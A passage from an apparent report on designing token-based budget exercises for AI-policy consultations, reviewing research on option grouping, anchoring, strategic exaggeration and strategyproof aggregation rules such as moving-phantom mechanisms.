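Participants may also treat the list as information. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein examined this in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, using decisions in which people pick only one option and so can't spread an allocation evenly. In one experiment, participants chose a charity to receive $10, knowing that the researchers would honour some of the choices. When three animal charities were listed separately and three environmental charities shared a line, 85% chose an animal charity. When the animal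 charities shared a line instead, 53% did. Across all the experiments, listing options separately raised the share of people choosing them by an average of 28 percentage points.

Participants also believed that separately listed options were more popular with other people. To test whether this belief affected their choices, Tannenbaum and colleagues had some participants estimate the popularity of each broad category before they saw the list. The effect of grouping fell from 41 points to 29, so beliefs about popularity seem to explain part of the effect, but most of it remained.

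If a ministry's consultation on AI lists five options about national security and one about jobs, participants may reasonably conclude that the ministry, or the public, considers security the bigger subject. People who know little about AI policy have more reason to rely on such clues.

### Limits of the evidence

Grouping doesn't always affect what people choose. Fox and colleagues also reported that people's choices of sweets depended on how the researchers distributed the varieties among bowls. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, found no such effect in adults in three similar experiments with 300 participants, even when they followed the original method closely. But dividing a budget is quite unlike choosing sweets from bowls. It is more like a game that Xing and colleagues describe, in which children distributed food tokens among zoo animals.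 Grouping affected children of every age tested, and younger children most.

The most useful check on the original work is *Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022), a preregistered replication with 607 Americans recruited online. It measured each effect as the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. For financial aid, the difference was 2.12, compared with 3.54 in the original, which is still very large. For charities, it was 0.43, compared with 1.34, so the charity effect is real but probably much smaller than 21% versus 55% suggests.

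Some of that drop may come from changes to the task. The plan replaced the original local charities with national ones, to suit participants from all over the United States. Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) records the expert review of the plan before data collection. One reviewer objected that people feel less attached to a country than to their own community. The reviewer also expected most participants to misunderstand the two-step version, because they had to divide 100% between national and international funds and then another 100% among the national ones.

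People with strong opinions seem less influenced by the list of options. Fox and colleagues found weaker effects among participants whose preferences were stronger or came to mind more easily, and among those with more experience of the options. The finding about experience is doubtful, because Li repeated the original experiment on choosing wines and found no sign of it. Li did not repeat the experiment on strong preferences. The Wesleyan results are a further reason for caution, because the list still influenced people there despite a campus dispute about financial aid.

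The list of options may well shape answers about AI policy too. Most people have never had to weigh model testing against liability rules, and their preferences about them are probably weaker than students' preferences about financial aid. Campaigners and specialists may have firmer preferences. If so, the same list could distort the public's answers more than those of the organised groups that respond to consultations.

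### Omissions, labels, length and order

Leaving an option out also distorts a budget, because people have to give its tokens to the remaining options. Ana gave 55 tokens to defense, 25 to tools, 15 to standards and 5 to liability. If the organiser had left out defense and she had kept the other three in proportion, she would have given tools 56, standards 33 and liability 11. She would appear to favour tools strongly, and the organiser couldn't tell from the data that her main concern was missing. Ratings are less prone to this problem, because she could give tools the same score whether or not defense was on the list. A write-in "other" option would at least help the organiser notice that something was missing, although people are less likely to think of an option than to recognise it.

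Wording can also favour an option. "Keeping children safe from AI" is a goal that nearly everyone shares, while "age checks for chatbot users" is a measure with drawbacks and opponents, even though a government might pursue the goal mainly through that measure. If a list mixes goals and measures, the result partly reflects that difference. Vague labels also make the answers hard to interpret. One person may put 40 tokens on "AI safety" to prevent human extinction and another to prevent car accidents, and the organiser can't tell which aim the tokens support. Stating who would do what under every option reduces both problems but makes the list longer.

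In Fiona's model, longer lists spread the tokens more evenly. With a w of 0.5, she gives surveillance 55 tokens when it is one of two options, 42.5 when it is one of four and 35 when it is one of ten. An option she considers worthless still gets 12.5 tokens on a list of four. An organiser therefore can't compare a subject's share on a short list with its share on a long one, even if both lists describe it in the same words.

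The evidence that order matters is weaker. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that grouping had a somewhat larger effect when the combined line came last on the list (33 points) than when it came first (27 points). They had not predicted this, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when their analysis allowed the effect to vary between experiments. Showing the options to each participant in random order is easy and prevents any one option from always having the best place. This balances the effect of order across the group but does not remove it from individual answers.

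### Ratings, rankings and split criteria

Ratings have no fixed total, so Fiona can score three company options without taking anything away from surveillance. That advantage disappears if the organiser adds up the scores and converts them to shares. Suppose she rates company rules 4 and surveillance 5, which gives them shares of 44% and 56%. If the list splits company rules into three options and she rates each of them 4, company rules get 12 of the 17 points, or 71%. The converted ratings exaggerate her support even more than her tokens did. Averaging the three scores would avoid the problem by keeping company rules at 4.

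Decision analysts have studied the same problem, which they call splitting bias, since the 1980s. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, which the researchers divided into a total of three to six criteria. An objective received more weight when it was divided into more criteria. This happened with several weighting methods, so the problem is not limited to allocating tokens. The effect was somewhat weaker with methods that infer weights from people's judgements of whole alternatives, as conjoint analysis does.

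However, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports an experiment in which splitting a criterion could either raise or lower its weight, and could change the order of the criteria. An organiser therefore can't safely reduce the result for every finely divided subject on the assumption that it received too much.

An even average alone is not evidence of partition dependence. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that average weights across a large group tend to approach equality and do not describe individuals. If half of the participants divide their tokens 80 to 20 and the other half 20 to 80, the average is an even split that nobody chose. The experiments on financial aid are more convincing because the researchers assigned the brackets at random, so differences of opinion can't easily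 explain the 45-point shift in the averages.

*Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) provides the most direct comparison of methods. It tested whether 146 university students tended to give every criterion the same weight when weighting criteria for choosing a form of public transport. This tendency was stronger with point allocation than with two methods in which people compare criteria with one another. Two methods that, like ratings, score each criterion separately with no fixed total also showed more of it than the comparison methods. The result favours comparisons over both tokens and ratings, and gives little reason to prefer ratings to tokens.

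Rankings and K-approval ballots are less prone to some of these effects but create others. Fiona would probably rank surveillance above each of the three company options, so it would stay in first place. With a limit of two approvals, she would choose surveillance and one company option, while people who care most about company rules could approve only two of the three. Each company option could then get fewer votes than a single combined option would. As the charity choices show, grouping can influence people even when they pick just one thing.

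### Remedies

The Wesleyan experiment suggests that the easiest remedy, telling participants that the groups are arbitrary, does almost nothing. Using groups of equal size works better where size has a clear meaning. Bogard and colleagues recommend dividing a population into equal fifths or tenths, or showing wealth per person instead of a group's total. When they showed people a country's wealth as each group's average, the grouping no longer had a statistically significant effect on how fair the distribution seemed. But it isn't obvious how to make "certification standards" and "liability" the same size, since neither contains a countable number of people.

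Randomly assigning participants to different groupings makes it possible to measure the effect, though not to prevent it. Suppose everyone thinks like Fiona, and half see two options while half see four. Company rules receive 45 tokens in the first group and 57.5 in the second. The even share is 25 points higher in the second group and the answer is 12.5 points higher, so w is 0.5, and working backwards from either answer gives the true preference of 40%. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* develops a correction based on a similar idea, that people start from an equal division within each branch of a value tree and adjust it too little.

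Corrections of this kind depend heavily on the model. Applied to the Wesleyan results, Fiona's formula gives a w of 0.68 and implies that people wanted 119% of the aid to go to families earning up to $75,000, which is impossible. With either set of brackets, participants gave the most to the poorest bracket and steadily less to each richer one, so they seem to have applied a sliding scale to whatever six lines they saw, rather than simply moving towards an even split. Reporting the results for each grouping separately is safer. If a priority comes first under all of them, the organiser can be fairly confident that the grouping didn't cause that result.

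Participants could also allocate tokens in two stages, first between broad subjects and then among each subject's parts. Fiona would give company rules 45 tokens however many parts they had. Rezaei and colleagues found that arranging criteria in a hierarchy reduced the tendency towards equal weights in all five methods they tested, though less equal weights aren't necessarily more accurate.

The drawback is that the result then depends on how the organiser lists the broad subjects. If the organiser divided surveillance into separate subjects for the police and the intelligence services, Fiona would give company rules about 37 tokens in the first stage instead of 45. The charity experiment shows the same danger, since its two-stage version raised the international fund's share from 21% to 55%, and neither figure is obviously correct. Two stages can also confuse people. Even in the one-stage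 task at Wesleyan, 17 of the 144 participants in the first experiment gave percentages that didn't add up to 100. The reviewer of Li's plan sensibly suggested making the second set of numbers add up to whatever the person gave the subject in the first stage.

It may also help to have people think about their priorities before they see the detailed list. Some support for this comes from Fox and colleagues' findings on preferences that come to mind easily, and from the smaller effect when participants estimated popularity first. An organiser could have people rate the broad subjects and write a sentence about what worries them most before showing them the tokens. This is a guess based on related experiments and has not been tested in budget exercises.

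Letting participants add options allows them to fill gaps in the list, and some AI consultations already let people write the statements that others vote on. There seems to be little direct evidence of how adding options affects allocations, and the practice gives organised groups a new way to influence them. If a campaign for company rules added two more versions of its proposal to Fiona's original list, it could raise her allocation to company rules from 45 tokens to 57.5 without submitting any false answers. The organiser can reduce this risk by collecting suggestions in an earlier round, merging duplicates and publishing the reasons for each merger before anyone receives tokens.

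## Do starting figures and other people's answers anchor allocations?

After settling the list of options, an organiser has to decide which numbers participants see before they answer. Those numbers can pull participants' answers toward them, an effect called anchoring. A budget allocation exercise can display several numbers that might have this effect.

| Number | Example | Is it relevant to the answer? |
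|---|---|---|
| Current spending | Defense now gets 80% | Yes, if people are dividing money |
| Starting position of a slider | Every slider begins at 25 | No |
| Example in the instructions | "For instance, 40, 30, 20, 10" | No |
| Size of the total | 10 million or 10 billion | Sometimes, since some programmes are useless below a certain size |
| Cost of a project | Training inspectors costs 3 million | Yes |
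| Average of earlier participants | Others have given tools 35 | Perhaps, if the others know something |

In a simple model of anchoring, a person's answer is a weighted average of their own view (70%) and the anchor (30%). Suppose Gita wants 40 tokens to go to testing AI models. If the screen shows 10, she reports 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31, and if it shows 50, she reports 43. The 30% is illustrative, and the experiments below suggest the real figure varies a great deal from task to task.

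Anchoring can produce the same answers as a habit of spreading tokens evenly. If four sliders all start at 25, the model turns Ana's preferred 55, 25, 15 and 5 into 46, 25, 18 and 11. She would give the same answer if she ignored the starting figures but moved 30% of the way towards an even split.

### Anchoring and learning

Seeing a figure for current spending can give people a good reason to change their answers. Perhaps Gita asked for 40 because she assumed that testing already received about 35. When she sees that it receives 10, she may decide that the testers couldn't usefully spend more than 31. Her new answer is better because she has learned something. But if the 10 was only an arbitrary starting position on a slider, 31 is a worse measure of what she wants than 40. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from her answer alone, so they have to look for other signs of learning.

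One sign that people are learning from a figure rather than anchoring on it is that it affects those who had the facts wrong the most. In German survey experiments by the economist Ludger Woessmann and his team, information about current spending strongly reduced support for public spending in areas from social security to defence. For school spending and teachers' salaries, where the team also knew people's prior beliefs, the effect was strongest among those who had guessed too low. Learning should also last. In *Obstacles to Efficient Allocations of Public Education Spending*, Werner told Germans about the benefits of spending on early education. Majority support for spending increases moved from the later stages of education to the early ones, and the effect persisted over two weeks.

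Facts don't always have this much influence. According to FSU IGC (2026), a research institute at Florida State University, Americans have greatly overestimated foreign aid for decades, but accurate figures don't necessarily change their views. In *News and Views on Public Finances*, a German survey on public debt, the effects of learning the true figures partly disappeared when historical figures anchored respondents' beliefs.

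In *Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs*, Lergetporer, Rittmannsberger and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing one spending figure affects people's estimates of spending in other areas. They asked 3,942 German adults to estimate annual government spending in five areas. Some first saw the true figure for one area (€27 billion for defence, €95 billion for education or €227 billion for social security). The control group saw no figure, and its average estimates add up to about €166 billion, compared with a true total of €397 billion.

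The education and social security figures raised people's guesses for the other areas, while the defence figure lowered most of them. Some of this adjustment was sensible, because one true figure gives a rough idea of how large government budgets are. But people who saw either of the two larger figures overshot on the small areas, and their total error was greater than the control group's. The order in which people ranked the areas hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring for token games, because an anchor that raises every number in proportion leaves the shares unchanged. Applying the result to token games is only an inference, though, because these people were estimating budgets rather than dividing one.

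Later in the survey, respondents rated whether the government should spend more or less in each area. People who had seen the figure for one area tended to want less spending there than the control group did, but their views on the other areas were mostly the same. Learning the actual figure easily explains this for education and social security, where the control group had underestimated spending by more than 70%. It explains the result less obviously for defence, where the average guess, about €40 billion, was too high. But a few enormous guesses may have inflated that average, so many people could still have guessed too low.

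Giving respondents the true figures for all five areas reduced their support for increases in every area. A token game couldn't detect such a general drop in support.

### Arbitrary numbers

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, covers 2,601 effect sizes, about half of which compare high anchors with low ones. On average, high anchors led to answers 0.83 standard deviations higher than low anchors, a large effect. The results varied widely. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from what the question asked about, or when participants had incentives.

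Anchors also affect the prices people put on public goods. *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods* (Green, Jacowitz and colleagues, 1998) found strong anchoring when a yes-or-no question named a price. *Testing and Calibrating the Measurement of Nonmarket Values for Oil Spills* (Hanemann and Krosnick, 2006) reviews several studies in which such a question pulled the amount people named afterwards towards the stated price. In one of those studies, asking for the amount first did not change the yes-or-no answers.

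An anchor that people know to be meaningless may have no effect. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. Each person said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then gave the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls wanted €6.07 on average and those with low rolls wanted €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For each extra euro in the rolled price, the price people wanted rose by about 2 cents (95% confidence interval −10 to +14 cents). Gita's model predicts 30 cents, so the weight in her model is too high for this task.

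Participants in a consultation are in a different position, because they don't set the sliders themselves and may assume that the organiser chose the starting figures for a reason. They also know less about AI policy than most people know about wine, and Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that anchoring may be easier with unfamiliar goods. (They were cautious enough to leave a worked example out of their own instructions, in case its numbers acted as an anchor.)

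The closest evidence for an on-screen token game comes from survey sliders. *Where Should I Start?* reports four web experiments with 490 to 3,744 respondents each. On 101-point scales, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the slider started there. On 7- and 21-point scales, the starting position had no consistent effect. In *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021) also found that the initial position affected answers in two student surveys, with 6,343 and 4,124 responses.

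A slider for 100 tokens has 101 positions, so it is the kind that caused problems. Letting people move tokens only in fives would reduce that to 21 positions, which might weaken the anchor but make answers somewhat less precise. This is a guess based on ordinary survey questions.

Dragging a slider may itself pull answers toward its starting point. Stanford's *Why clicks and movements matter in digital survey responses* (2025) describes ten experiments by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav with nearly 23,000 participants. In one, people rated how well "I am bossy" described them on a scale from 1 to 8. Those who dragged a slider averaged 3.77 and those who clicked a button averaged 4.02, although both groups began at the same point. When the slider started on the right, answers moved to the right. Brucks and Levav think people make up their minds while dragging, and so pay more attention to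 the positions they pass first. The gap is about 4% of the scale's length, or about 4 tokens in 100 if it carried over directly to a budget exercise.

### Adjusting a displayed budget

In *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2018) made the displayed budget part of the method. They showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a US federal budget with three spending items (defence; healthcare; and transport, science and education) plus income tax. Each person could move the figures a limited distance towards their preference. After every ten submissions, the researchers replaced the displayed budget with the average of those ten. They reduced the limit about every 60 submissions.

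The researchers tested three kinds of limit, each with three groups of about 200 people. Every group worked on two budgets with different starting figures, which made six runs per limit.

| What the limit applied to | What a limit of 10 would allow | Where the runs ended |
|---|---|---|
| Each item separately | 10 on every item | All six runs reached the same budget |
| The sum of the squared changes | 10 on one item, or 5 on each of four | A group's two runs came together, but the three groups settled on two different budgets |
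| The sum of the changes | 10 on one item, or 2.5 on each of four | Runs did not reliably come together, even within one group |

Tightening a limit could make any process look settled, so Garg and colleagues also measured people's movements as a fraction of the limit. By the end, these movements nearly cancelled out in most cases. The starting budget therefore made no lasting difference under the first limit, but it may have under the third.

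Gita's model shows why a moving anchor can do less harm than a fixed one. If everyone wants 40, the first display shows 10 and people can move the figure freely, the first person reports 31. The second sees 31 and reports 37.3, and the third sees 37.3 and reports 39.2. If the display had stayed at 10, all three would have reported 31. Garg and colleagues likewise argue that anchoring would only slow the process under the first limit, as long as it affects people similarly.

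However, all the runs shared an anchor, because participants saw beside every item how far the figure was from the 2016 budget. The experiment shows that people could move away from an odd starting point, but not what they would have chosen without the 2016 figures.

Garg and colleagues also had some people set their ideal budget directly, using sliders that started at the 2016 figures. The most common answer for every item was the starting position. The researchers call this strong anchoring, but 2016 spending was also the middle of the scale, and some people may have wanted to keep the budget as it was. Changing the label while keeping the numbers is one way to separate these explanations. A highway safety task in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) does something similar. One version offers plain percentage splits, while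 others include an option to "maintain present budget amounts".

A second set of sliders gave clearer evidence, because the starting position had no meaning. People rated how much they cared about each item from 0 to 10, with each slider starting at 5. They rarely went below 5, and raised the scores of items they cared about more. Even here, they may have thought high scores would make their opinions count for more.

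Many participants also seemed not to mind much where the figures ended up. Under the first limit, moving one item didn't reduce how far they could move the others. Yet among people who were far from their stated ideal and had written longer explanations, only about 40% moved an item as far as they could. If Gita would be content with anything from 30 to 45 tokens, a displayed number could determine which amount in that range she reports, and her answer would still be true.

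This is the closest thing to a direct test of anchoring in a budget exercise, but unlike in a token game, participants could increase every kind of spending and accept a larger deficit. The limit that worked best let them change each item independently, which is impossible with a fixed total of 100 tokens.

Some real consultations combine a fixed total with a starting budget. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) describes one in Austin, Texas, in which residents moved money between city services, including the police, in steps of $250,000. Shifting $10 million takes 40 steps, so answers close to the current budget could reflect approval, anchoring or a reluctance to make so many adjustments.

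### Other people's numbers

In the second part of the wine experiment by Ioannidis and colleagues, participants traded bottles in markets of two or eight people and could see one another's offers. Afterwards, their valuations were closer to those of the people they had traded with, especially in the larger markets. Some of this may have been learning, since other people can have a better idea of what a bottle of wine is worth. Other people's allocations are less obviously informative about how much Gita should care about surveillance, although she may see their wishes as a reason to compromise.

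Showing participants the average so far also makes their answers less independent. If the first 20 participants happen to favour tools and everyone after them sees that average, later errors will tend to lean towards tools as well instead of cancelling out.

Group discussion carries a similar risk, because the first figures someone mentions could anchor everyone else's. Organisers can't easily randomise those figures as they can a slider's starting position. This risk is inferred from studies of individuals, as there seems to be no direct test of whether a first speaker's figure anchors token allocations.

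Ratings are less exposed to anchors of this sort because a row of buttons from 1 to 5 usually has no starting answer, though a rating slider does have a starting position. Ratings also have other weaknesses. For example, Toepoel, Das and van Soest found in *Design of Web Questionnaires* that respondents take meaning from the layout and numbering of a five-point scale as well as its words.

### Blank fields, random starts and private answers

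The best evidence is for blank fields, though it comes from ordinary survey questions. *Where Should I Start?* included sliders with no starting position, which respondents had to click to activate. Few people skipped these questions on the 7- and 21-point scales, but more did on the 101-point scales.

Typing numbers into boxes also removes the starting position, but *Slider Scale or Text Box* (Thomas and Kyung, 2018) showed in 11 experiments that people can give systematically different numbers in text boxes than on sliders. In the polls for *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, people typed their amounts and could press a button to rescale them to a total of 100. That button would have changed Ben's first attempt of 40, 40, 40 and 10 to about 31, 31, 31 and 8, so he wouldn't have had to make an arbitrary cut.

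Random starting positions are already in use, but there is little evidence on how well they work. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) describes a survey on policy priorities in which linked sliders began at a randomly drawn answer in each of 19 rounds. Random starts prevent one starting figure from pulling everybody the same way, but answers are still pulled toward wherever the sliders begin. With four options and 100 tokens, random starts that treat the options alike average 25 tokens per option, so people like Gita would report 35.5 on average instead of 40.

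Random starts let an organiser measure anchoring in the group. Gita's answers differ by 12 tokens when the starting figures differ by 40, so the starting figure has a weight of 30%. Correcting each person's answer separately would be much harder because, in the words of one paper's title, *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*.

Having people answer privately, before they discuss the exercise or see current spending, would at least keep other people's answers and current figures from influencing the first allocation. The valuation surveys that Hanemann and Krosnick review offer some support, since the anchoring there came from naming a price before people gave their own. An organiser could collect one allocation, show current spending, let people revise their answers and publish both results. Researchers don't seem to have tested this with tokens, and people may stick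 too closely to their first answers, because a number they have just chosen can also be an anchor.

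## Can participants gain by exaggerating, and do they?

A participant who knows how the organiser will combine the answers can misstate their preferred budget to influence the result. Suppose Hana, Ivan and Jo each divide 100 tokens between options A and B. Hana wants A to get 60 tokens, Ivan wants 50 and Jo wants 20. If all three answer honestly, the mean for A is 43.3, which is 16.7 tokens from Hana's ideal. If Hana reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 56.7, only 3.3 tokens from her ideal. The median is 50 whether or not she exaggerates.

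Participants can sometimes gain most by understating what they want. Suppose Ivan and Jo give A 95 and 85 tokens, and Hana still wants it to get 60. If she answers honestly, the mean will be 80. If she reports 0, the mean will be 60, but anyone reading her answer would conclude that she opposes A, when she would actually give it most of the budget.

With two options, the median protects against both tactics if people prefer results closer to their ideal. In the original example, Hana can lower the median by reporting less than 50, but that would move it further from what she wants.

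If everyone exaggerates, the mean can still be reasonable. When Hana reports 100 tokens for A, Jo reports 0 and Ivan reports 50, the mean is 50. None of them can do better by changing only their own answer, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. People who stay honest while others exaggerate have the most to lose. If only Hana exaggerates, the mean is 56.7, although Jo wants 20.

Widespread exaggeration does more damage to what the organiser learns about individuals. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, show that when answers are averaged and no two people have the same ideal split, at most one person in equilibrium gives something to every option. In one of their examples, the five participants include someone who wants a split of 20, 20 and 60 and someone who wants 10, 65 and 25. In equilibrium, each of the five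 puts all 100 tokens on one option, so the organiser learns no more than if each had voted for a single option.

### Moving-phantom rules

Medians are harder to use with three or more options because they may not add up to the budget. Suppose Hana now wants to divide her tokens 70, 20, 10 among A, B and C, while Ivan wants 10, 70, 20 and Jo wants 20, 10, 70. The median for every option is 20, so 40 of the 100 tokens are left over.

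An organiser could scale the medians up in proportion so that they total 100, which would give each option 33.3. But then Hana could again gain by exaggerating. If she reports 100, 0, 0, the medians become 20, 10 and 20, which scale up to 40, 20 and 40.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, found a way to make the medians fit the budget while keeping their protection against exaggeration. For each option, the organiser adds fictional answers, called phantoms, to the real ones and takes the median of the whole set. There is always one more phantom than there are participants. All the phantoms start at 0 and rise until the medians add up to 100. Rules of this kind differ in how they move the phantoms, and Freeman and colleagues call them *moving-phantom mechanisms*.

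In their *independent markets* rule, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise, except that none can pass 100. With three participants there are four phantoms, and the calculation for Hana, Ivan and Jo goes as follows:

- With all four phantoms at 0, most of the seven numbers for each option are 0. Every median is therefore 0.
- With the phantoms at 0, 10, 20 and 30, the numbers for option A are 0, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30 and 70. The median is 20, and the same is true of B and C, so the total is 60.
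- With the phantoms at 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100, every median is 33.3. The total is 100, and the phantoms stop.

The table shows the result under each rule if Hana reports 100, 0, 0 while the others stay honest. The last column is the number of tokens that would have to move to turn that result into her true ideal. If she is honest too, the number is 36.7 under all three rules.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Result if Hana exaggerates | Tokens in the wrong place for Hana |
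|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 43.3, 26.7, 30 | 26.7 |
| Medians scaled up to 100 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 40, 20, 40 | 30 |
| Independent markets | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 36.7 |

Freeman and colleagues prove that no participant can gain by misreporting under any moving-phantom rule. They split the effect of a lie into two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay where honest answers would have put them, and any median that Hana's lie changes moves away from what she wants, just as with two options. In the second, the phantoms shift to bring the total back to 100. This shift may help her, but it only cancels the surplus or shortfall that her lie created, so it can't help her by more than the first step hurt her.

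The proof assumes that people judge a result only by how many tokens are in the wrong place, not by which options gain or lose them. In an example that Freeman and colleagues use to illustrate independent markets, three people want to divide 100 tokens among options A, B and C as 0, 50, 50; 50, 50, 0; and 90, 0, 10, and the result is 40, 40, 20. Suppose the first person puts all 100 tokens on C instead. The result becomes 50, 25, 25. By the proof's measure this is worse for her, because 50 tokens are now in the wrong place instead of 40. But C has gained 5 tokens, so she benefits from exaggerating if a token for C matters to her more than five times as much as a token for any other option.

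A consultation on AI is likely to attract some people like this, such as a campaigner who has views on all four cybersecurity priorities but cares mainly about liability. The guarantee may not hold for them.

Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*, find a similar limit for a rule for knapsack ballots. They prove that the rule is strategyproof if people count misplaced money in the same way, but they can prove only a weaker result if people value each project differently and the benefit of extra money levels off. A voter should still support the projects she favours among those that would win without her, but she may have reason to misreport the rest.

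### The cost of strategyproofness

Goel and colleagues studied a rule that is easier to explain than moving phantoms. A person who gives an option four tokens casts one vote for each of that option's first four tokens. The organiser counts the votes for every token and funds the tokens with the most. In one of their examples, three people divide 10 tokens among three options as 4, 5, 1; 3, 5, 2; and 0, 0, 10. Exactly ten tokens get at least two votes, so the final budget is 3, 5, 2.

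This rule minimizes the total number of misplaced tokens, but it can leave a large minority with nothing. Freeman and colleagues describe 100 voters who want the whole budget to go to one option and 99 who want it all to go to another. The first option gets the entire budget, whereas the mean would split it almost evenly. Similarly, if every family voted to spend all the education money on its local school, the most populous district would get all of it.

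Independent markets avoids this. When each participant wants to give the whole budget to a single option, each option gets a share equal to its share of supporters. Freeman and colleagues call this property *proportionality*. They prove that with only two options, just one strategyproof rule is proportional, treats participants equally and doesn't jump when an answer changes slightly. That rule spaces the phantoms evenly from 0 to 100. In the original two-option example, it gives option A 50 tokens, the same amount it got under the mean when everyone exaggerated.

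With more options, proportionality can produce a result that everyone likes less than some alternative. Suppose one person wants a division of 80, 20, 0 and another wants 80, 0, 20. The independent markets method produces 60, 20, 20, although both people wanted 80 for the first option and would prefer 80, 10, 10. The result is therefore not *Pareto optimal*, the economists' term for a result that can't be changed to suit someone better without suiting someone else worse.

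No choice of rule can avoid this problem entirely. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no rule can be strategyproof, proportional and always Pareto optimal. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) introduces strategyproof rules without moving phantoms, a kind of rule that some had hoped would be fairer. But it shows that the known limits on how closely a moving-phantom rule can approach a fair share also apply to these rules, as long as they treat people and options equally and respond smoothly to the answers.

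Cembrano and colleagues calculate how much proportionality can reduce average satisfaction. They score each person's satisfaction as the number of tokens that go where that person wanted them. Suppose half the participants want to fund only A, and the rest divide equally into groups that want to fund only B, C or D. If all 100 tokens go to A, A's supporters score 100 and everyone else scores 0, for an average of 50. If the tokens are split proportionally, 50 to A and 16.7 to each of the others, A's supporters score 50 and everyone else scores 16.7, for an average of 33.3. Average satisfaction is therefore 1.5 times as high when A gets everything.

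That is the worst case for four options. With m options, the best proportional rules can fall short by a factor of up to (√m + 1)/2, or 2 for a list of nine. One of these rules is Cembrano and colleagues' UtilProp, a moving-phantom rule. It never does worse on this measure than any previously known strategyproof and proportional rule, which is a good reason to choose it over independent markets. But whether an organiser should want the highest average is a political question, since in this example the highest average leaves half the participants with nothing.

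Proportionality is also a weak guarantee, because it applies only when each participant wants to fund just one option. Most people in a token game spread their tokens. Cembrano and colleagues consider a stronger condition that also covers these people. It gives each person an equal slice of the budget and requires the organiser to spend that slice only on options that have not already received more than the person wanted. They prove that no strategyproof rule can meet this condition while treating all options alike, so an organiser who wants both has to accept some opportunities for manipulation.

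Another drawback is that few participants would be able to follow moving phantoms, whereas anyone can check a mean with a calculator. A government could publish the answers and the code, but people who dislike the result may find it easier to distrust a method they don't understand.

### Equal and quadratic prices

So far, we have assumed that each participant has an ideal division of the budget and wants no option to get more than its share in that division. Some people instead want as much support as possible for the things they value, and for them it matters how much of their budget each vote uses.

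Suppose Kofi values each vote for A at 3 and each vote for B or C at 1, and that each further vote for an option has as much influence as the first. He has 100 tokens, and each token buys one vote. Dividing them 60, 20, 20 would match his values and be worth 180 + 20 + 20 = 220 to him. Putting them all on A would be worth 300. His best answer therefore gives nothing to B and C, even though he cares about both.

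Now suppose he has 99 credits for quadratic voting. His best choice is 9 votes for A, 3 for B and 3 for C, which uses 81 + 9 + 9 = 99 credits and is worth 27 + 3 + 3 = 33. If he spent everything on A, he would get about 9.9 votes, worth just under 30. Each extra vote for A takes more credits than the last, so eventually he does better by spending on B and C. The ninth vote for A takes 17 credits and the third vote for B takes only 5, and the two return roughly the same value per credit.

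Kofi's quadratic votes are in the ratio 3 to 1 to 1, the same as his values. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, derive this result for any number of issues. They stress that it depends on constant influence, which is a strong assumption when the votes decide whether proposals pass or fail. A vote matters more in a close contest. If an extra vote for B were four times as likely to change the outcome as one for A or C, Kofi should act as if his values were 3, 4 and 1. He would cast about 5.9 votes for A, 7.8 for B and 2.0 for C, and B would look like his top priority.

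Constant influence is more realistic in a consultation that reports averages, because every extra token moves the mean by the same amount. People like Kofi therefore have a real incentive to concentrate equal-price tokens. The incentive is weaker for people who think the first tokens for an option do more good than later ones, because they have a sincere reason to spread their tokens.

### Evidence on behaviour

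The clearest evidence on whether people exaggerate in a token game comes from a laboratory experiment by Puppe and Rollmann. They put 120 people, mainly students, into groups of five and had each group divide 100 units among three projects. They gave each participant an ideal division and paid them more the closer the group's result came to it. Half the groups used the mean of their members' proposals, and half used the medians, rescaled to add up to 100. Participants first played without knowing one another's ideals and later played with full information.

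Only 6.2% of answers under the mean were honest, compared with 19.0% under the rescaled medians. People quickly learned to exaggerate. Under the mean, the share of honest answers fell from about 21% in the first round without information about others to 2% in the fifth. These two figures exclude a few participants for whom honesty was the best strategy. Nearly half of all answers under the mean were at or close to the equilibrium strategy, which usually meant putting everything on one project.

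Participants can also manipulate rescaled medians. In one set of ideals, a participant wants a division of 20, 20, 60, and honest answers from everyone produce 12.5, 12.5, 75. If she reports 35, 35, 30, the medians fall to 10, 10, 30, and scaling them up gives her 20, 20, 60. Nobody in that role discovered this, or a similar trick that worked under another set of ideals. A flaw that takes this much calculation to exploit may matter less than the obvious flaw in the mean, unless someone publishes instructions for exploiting it.

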